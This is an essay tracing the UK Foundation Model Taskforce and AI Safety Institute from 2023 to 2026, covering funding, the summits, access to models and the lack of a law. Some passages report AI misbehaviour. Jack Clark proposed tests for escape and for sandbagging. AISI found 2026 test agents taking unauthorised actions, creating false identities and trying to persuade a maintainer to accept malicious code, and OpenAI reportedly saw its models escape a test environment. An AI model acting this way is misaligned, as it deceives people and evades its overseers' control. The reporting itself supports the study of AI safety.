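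Hogarth began recruiting on Twitter the same day. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety," he wrote, as quoted to the effective altruists in *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (ojorgensen, 2023). He asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch. A short form asked them which technical projects the government most needed to do in the next few months, and how they wanted to advance them. When the form's address changed that afternoon, Clifford posted the new one on the forum himself. Within a week of Hillebrandt's post, the Taskforce's chair was describing the whole sum as safety money, though nothing suggests that the post influenced him.

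### Mowshowitz changes his mind

Mowshowitz led his next issue with Hogarth's appointment and called him "an excellent choice". He now thought the Taskforce was the best chance of real progress against extinction risk, and he sent readers to the recruitment form, which he liked because it looked like something a start-up would make. He was much less pleased with Washington, where President Biden and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, were talking about bias, jobs and democracy. He feared rules that would stifle useful AI without reducing the risk of extinction.

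A few weeks later Mowshowitz wrote a post urging qualified readers to join the Taskforce. He was confident, from "a combination of sources", that it had strong backing inside government, though he warned that such backing is always fragile. He believed that it was focused on the risk of extinction and that the people in charge understood what addressing that risk would take. Its main problem was a shortage of staff who could start immediately, with only months left before the summit. He thought readers could do nothing more useful than join, except perhaps found a large organisation of their own.

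The budget and the April plan for it had not changed since AI #16. Mowshowitz had changed his mind because of the chair, the chair's approach to recruiting and what sources had told him. The LessWrong critics had warned against evidence like the choice of chair, and readers could not check what the sources had said. Mowshowitz may also have overstated the focus on extinction. Hogarth told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous pathogens. These risks are more serious than a biased chatbot, and a pathogen could kill a great many people. But they come from human misuse, while the essay had been mainly about systems that escape human control.

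Mowshowitz also wrote that "we likely only get one shot at this", and a reader asked why. Another reader suggested that voters and journalists watch public money closely, so a failed Taskforce would make a second one politically risky to propose, and a second failure would look even worse for the politicians behind it. The first reader accepted this as long as circumstances stayed about the same, but expected them to change, and so expected more taskforces eventually. Mowshowitz replied that opponents would use a failure to defeat any later attempt, and that the people who had used up their influence on this one would have none left. He thought that unusually many things had already gone right, and that a second effort would probably be "fake".

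Hogarth's essay supports the first reader. In it, he predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. Such a catastrophe would create a second chance even if the first had gone badly, though it would be a terrible way to get one. Mowshowitz had a stronger case about the next few years. Another reader pointed out that the Conservatives would almost certainly lose power in about a year, and worried that a Labour government would shift its attention to offensive chatbots and lost jobs.

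### What should the Taskforce do?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* on 5 July. He was on paternity leave and stressed that the views were his own. He wanted the taskforce to concentrate on evaluating frontier models, and he ranked its possible tasks.

First, it had to be able to put any question to any important model, or it would achieve nothing useful. He thought it could do about 90 per cent of the work through companies' ordinary interfaces for software developers, and would need the weights only for models without such an interface, such as one that had leaked. Next, it should look for signs of misalignment and for dangerous misuse, especially where officials could check a model's answers against classified information. To test for deception, he suggested asking a model how it could break out of the closed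 environment it runs in, then looking for signs that it is pretending to know less than it does.

Clark warned that evaluation is much harder than officials suppose. In hundreds of conversations, he had met policymakers who assumed good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. He compared the work to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a man keeps stepping on rakes that hit him in the face. He thought governments would learn something even from the Taskforce's difficulties, if it tried hard and published them. He was less keen on regular reports, which can feel like policy work while changing little, and he ranked research grants last.

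All this would take fifteen to twenty people, most of them technical, who would not need to know how to train a frontier model. Clark wrote because he feared that companies would capture their regulators while building ever stronger systems, in "a quiet and dull transfer of power". Governments had little time to learn enough to judge the companies' claims themselves. The warning is unusual from a founder of one of those companies. Still, his plan would have been easy for Anthropic to accept, since testers would mostly see what a paying customer sees.

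Conjecture, a London alignment company, asked for far more on 21 July. Its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) argued that no existing evaluation could show a model to be safe. Testers learn only about the abilities their questions bring out, and they can't tell how many they have missed. Tests can therefore provide good evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe.

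Conjecture therefore wanted tests during training as well as after it, and the power to end a training run when a model failed. If the government could only forbid a release, the company would still have the finished model. It could use the model internally or release it in another country, and somebody could steal it. Companies would have to register large training runs in advance. They would face audits and close monitoring above one level of computation, the "Frontier Threshold". Training above a higher level, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default until somebody had a credible plan for controlling the result. Conjecture also proposed an international laboratory modelled on Hogarth's Island, and a public website listing each company's own estimate of the chance that its AI would cause human extinction. Companies could refuse to answer, but the site would show a blank or the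 Taskforce's best guess.

Clark and Conjecture agreed that evaluations were poor but disagreed about what to do until they improved. Clark thought governments had to learn to measure these systems before they could regulate them well, and he gave new regulation a lower priority, partly because proposing it makes enemies. Conjecture did not want to wait, because a dangerous model might exist before the science was ready. Its argument about finished models is good, and Clark's plan does not really address it. But the Taskforce could start on most of Clark's list as soon as it had staff and access. Conjecture's main demands needed an Act of Parliament, and the government had said in March that it did not want new AI laws yet.

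### Criticism from researchers of present harms

Other researchers thought the attention to extinction was the problem. When Hogarth and more than 1,800 others signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, sharply criticised it. According to Hogarth's essay, the institute called dangerous God-like AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulation to focus instead on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. On this view, warnings of extinction help the companies by making their products sound extremely powerful.

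Hogarth replied that present and future harms overlap and that people should tackle both urgently. He thought this should be possible with billions of dollars going into the field. He also noted that Gebru herself had called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and recommended systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose, which is close to what many alignment researchers were saying. He was right that the two sides could agree on quite a lot. The charge of hype also fits him rather badly, since he asked for laws that would have stopped the companies from building their main product. It better fits a company that warns of danger but asks only for light rules.

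Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) made a related criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July, and mentioned the British Taskforce. They said large AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate, just as governments were deciding what research to fund. The cuts suggest that one kind of work displaced the other, but they don't prove it, since a company may cut a team simply to save money.

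The strongest argument about Britain came from the law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, who observed in *What's the rush* that the regulators in charge of AI were short of resources and that most of the new money was going elsewhere. He included in this both the Taskforce and the research centre for "responsible and trustworthy AI", so he was not objecting only to work on extinction. He accepted that such investments could be worthwhile, but not at the expense of the regulators who had to deal with the harms AI was already causing.

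Hogarth's reply is weaker here because it was about the billions that companies were spending, which a regulator can't draw on. The advice from Clark and Conjecture also depended on others doing this work. Clark gave tests of AI's effects on society a lower priority because universities, think tanks and companies were already working on them. Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to leave every model below the Frontier Threshold to other regulators, who Sanchez-Graells said could not afford the job they already had.

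## What became of the taskforce, the summit and the promise of access?

By September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 12 September its chair, Hogarth, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, where a member asked whether people were overrating large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Hogarth said he would pick "underhyped" (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). He thought companies might give their models up to a million times more computing power within a decade. GPT-4 was the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and he expected there to be about ten by the middle of 2024. He wondered how safe this spread would be.

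### From taskforce to institute

On 2 November, the second day of the summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and kept Hogarth as chair. The Taskforce had spent four months building what ministers called the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Its outside advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, would advise the institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, AISI would test new models before and after their release and study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which the government called the most unlikely but extreme risk. Its first task was to prepare for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024.

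The new institute's role was very different from what Mowshowitz had inferred from the April plan. It was to test models built by others, and its remit included loss of control, though ministers thought that very unlikely.

It is harder to trace how the £100 million was spent. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats it as AISI's money and says it greatly exceeded what the EU and the United States gave their own equivalents. This supports Sunak's boast about outspending other governments better than anything he said in June 2023. But the paper gives only the total, so some of the money could still have gone on the public-service pilots planned that April. Much of the computing came from a £300 million network of supercomputers, which had a separate budget and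 to which AISI had priority access. So Britain did invest in AI infrastructure, as Mowshowitz had expected, but safety researchers were among those given priority to use it.

Britain has not built a rival to GPT-4 or its successors with public money. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the government was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He preferred to back narrower fields in which Britain was strong, such as drug discovery and mathematics, and said that most of the government's focus was on getting people and businesses to adopt AI. The government still pursued its aims of April 2023, but mostly outside AISI.

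In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said the name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Protection against cyberattacks and fraud is still mundane safety by Mowshowitz's definition. Researchers of present harms had more reason to object to the exclusion of bias and freedom of speech than people worried about extinction, who found those parts of mundane safety least relevant.

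De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. The latest Budget committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The office gave no separate figure for the institute, so the total is little guide to its budget.

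AISI is well regarded in Parliament, though MPs have complained about how it treats them. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. AISI had finally offered a date during the recess, when members would be away.

### What AISI found in 2026

In May 2026 AISI published results on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the length of the tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well above that trend.

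Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a second set of 122 cyber tests on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In 10 of the tests, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. It failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

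AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use. They do show that a capable model may deceive strangers to finish a task, which is much closer to Hogarth's fears than a biased chatbot is. In July 2023 Jack Clark had proposed asking a model how it might break out of its test environment. Three years later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, during a test that did not involve AISI.

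AISI's own precautions also failed in the July tests. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents, including AISI's. The institute stopped the tests and began to tighten its limits on internet access and to monitor tests as they ran. Clark had hoped that governments would publish their difficulties so that others could learn from them, and AISI did so here by publishing its investigation.

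On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, by then Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this out to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by the MP who questioned him. AISI also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). People who feared extinction in 2023 had wanted somebody inside government to give prime ministers this kind of warning.

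### Bletchley and the summits after it

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States and the EU. The 29 signatories recognised that frontier AI poses particular risks, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that countries need to work together on them. Governments and companies also agreed to cooperate on testing models. The participants set up an international panel to report regularly on the science, and planned further summits.

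The declaration expressed shared concern and required nothing of companies. But in June reporters in Washington had asked why anyone would listen to a "mid-sized nation", and five months later the United States and China had both signed a text that Britain had organised.

Hillebrandt's hope for a "race to the top" partly came true. The United States announced its own safety institute at about the same time as Britain, and an international network of such bodies followed. But other governments were more willing to set up institutes than to match Britain's funding.

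The later summits focused less on safety. South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, and added innovation and inclusivity to the aims. China did not sign the main declaration. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their frontier models tolerable. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. China signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States refused. India, the next host, named its 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

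The Korean promises were voluntary, and British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of breaking them. They objected to how little it disclosed when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*.

Burnham is now trying to bring safety back through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. This is a recent interest of his. Shortly before he took office, AI was "not a priority" for him, according to Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, who predicted that an AI shock might test this. In November 2026 attackers hit the work and pensions ministry, apparently with the help of AI. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He now wants a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

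- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also gave Sunak credit for founding AISI, which he called "a global asset".

### Did the companies keep their promise?

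OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said little more at Bletchley about the access they had promised in June. The government's announcement of AISI included friendly statements from all three chief executives. Sam Altman, for example, said he looked forward to working with the institute. None of the three mentioned letting the institute test a model before release.

According to Computer Weekly, Politico had reported that AISI could not get access to some models before their release, although companies had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to provide it. On 28 May 2024 the Commons science committee called the lack of access a "major concern", while praising AISI's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Tech Monitor.

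Jack Clark described a much better arrangement at Anthropic. In 2024 remarks quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, he said Britain had built "a testing institute that moves as quickly as a tech startup". He said Anthropic gave AISI access and it began large-scale tests at once. Both accounts may be true, since the reports were about some models and Clark spoke for one company. But if companies could choose which models to submit, the doubters were right that the promise was weak.

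Access then seems to have improved. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after. In another ministerial answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said the findings led to "tangible changes" in models before companies released them. This is the main benefit supporters had hoped for, because faults are easier to fix before millions of people are using the model.

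In July 2026 the minister, Narayan, told MPs that AISI was getting access to the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. If so, the three companies that promised access were keeping their promise, but this is hard for outsiders to check. Six months earlier, a parliamentarian had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3 model. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government would not give "a running commentary" because the subject was commercially sensitive and a matter of security.

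The arrangement has no basis in statute. The government has signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally has no legal force, with each of the three companies. When a parliamentarian asked in March 2026 whether these contained specific, measurable commitments, Narayan only referred to the published texts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. British law still leaves the decision to the company if testers find something bad.

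In 2023 the debate about access was over whether companies would keep their word, but by 2026 the American government had become a problem too. Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Researchers then told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They were talking about Britain's use of AI in general, not AISI's tests, but a government that can stop a company from selling a model abroad could probably also stop it from sharing one with foreign testers.

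Some MPs also worry that officials and companies are too close. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak set up the Taskforce, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on AI research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

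### Three years without a law

Britain has not passed a law on frontier AI. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Kyle, then in opposition, mocked him as an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave dangers and then done little about them. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but proposed none.

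Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, it told the science committee that it would shortly consult on them and give AISI a basis in statute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* described a bill as in preparation. But no such law had followed by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. They thought ministers might fear losing American investment. Kyle, now responsible for the subject, said governments needed "a sense of humility" with companies that outspent the whole British state on innovation.

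Ritchie and colleagues consider Britain a world leader in coordinating work on AI safety, and they recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced development. Breese (2026) is more critical in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reporting that the government wanted to lead the world while struggling to agree which risks its rules should address and how far they should go. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

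Narayan sounded firmer in October, when he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later ministers proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill that would help them learn how AI incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause in the same bill would go much further, giving the government a legal right to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

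The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the British system that month. Among other things, the government had:

- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to stop a company from deploying a model;
- too little control over training and over how companies use models internally before release.

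Conjecture had asked for powers of this kind in July 2023.

The government has responded by seeking an international agreement before any dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, although Burnham had made independent checks one of his four global principles only a week earlier. Reynolds told the BBC that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

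Reynolds is right that Britain has limited power over frontier companies, since most are American or Chinese. But the three that matter most already let AISI test their main models before release, so a law requiring this would probably be a small burden on them. If ministers think these companies would withhold a model from Britain rather than accept compulsory tests, they can't be very confident that the companies will keep volunteering once AISI finds a problem that ought to delay a release.
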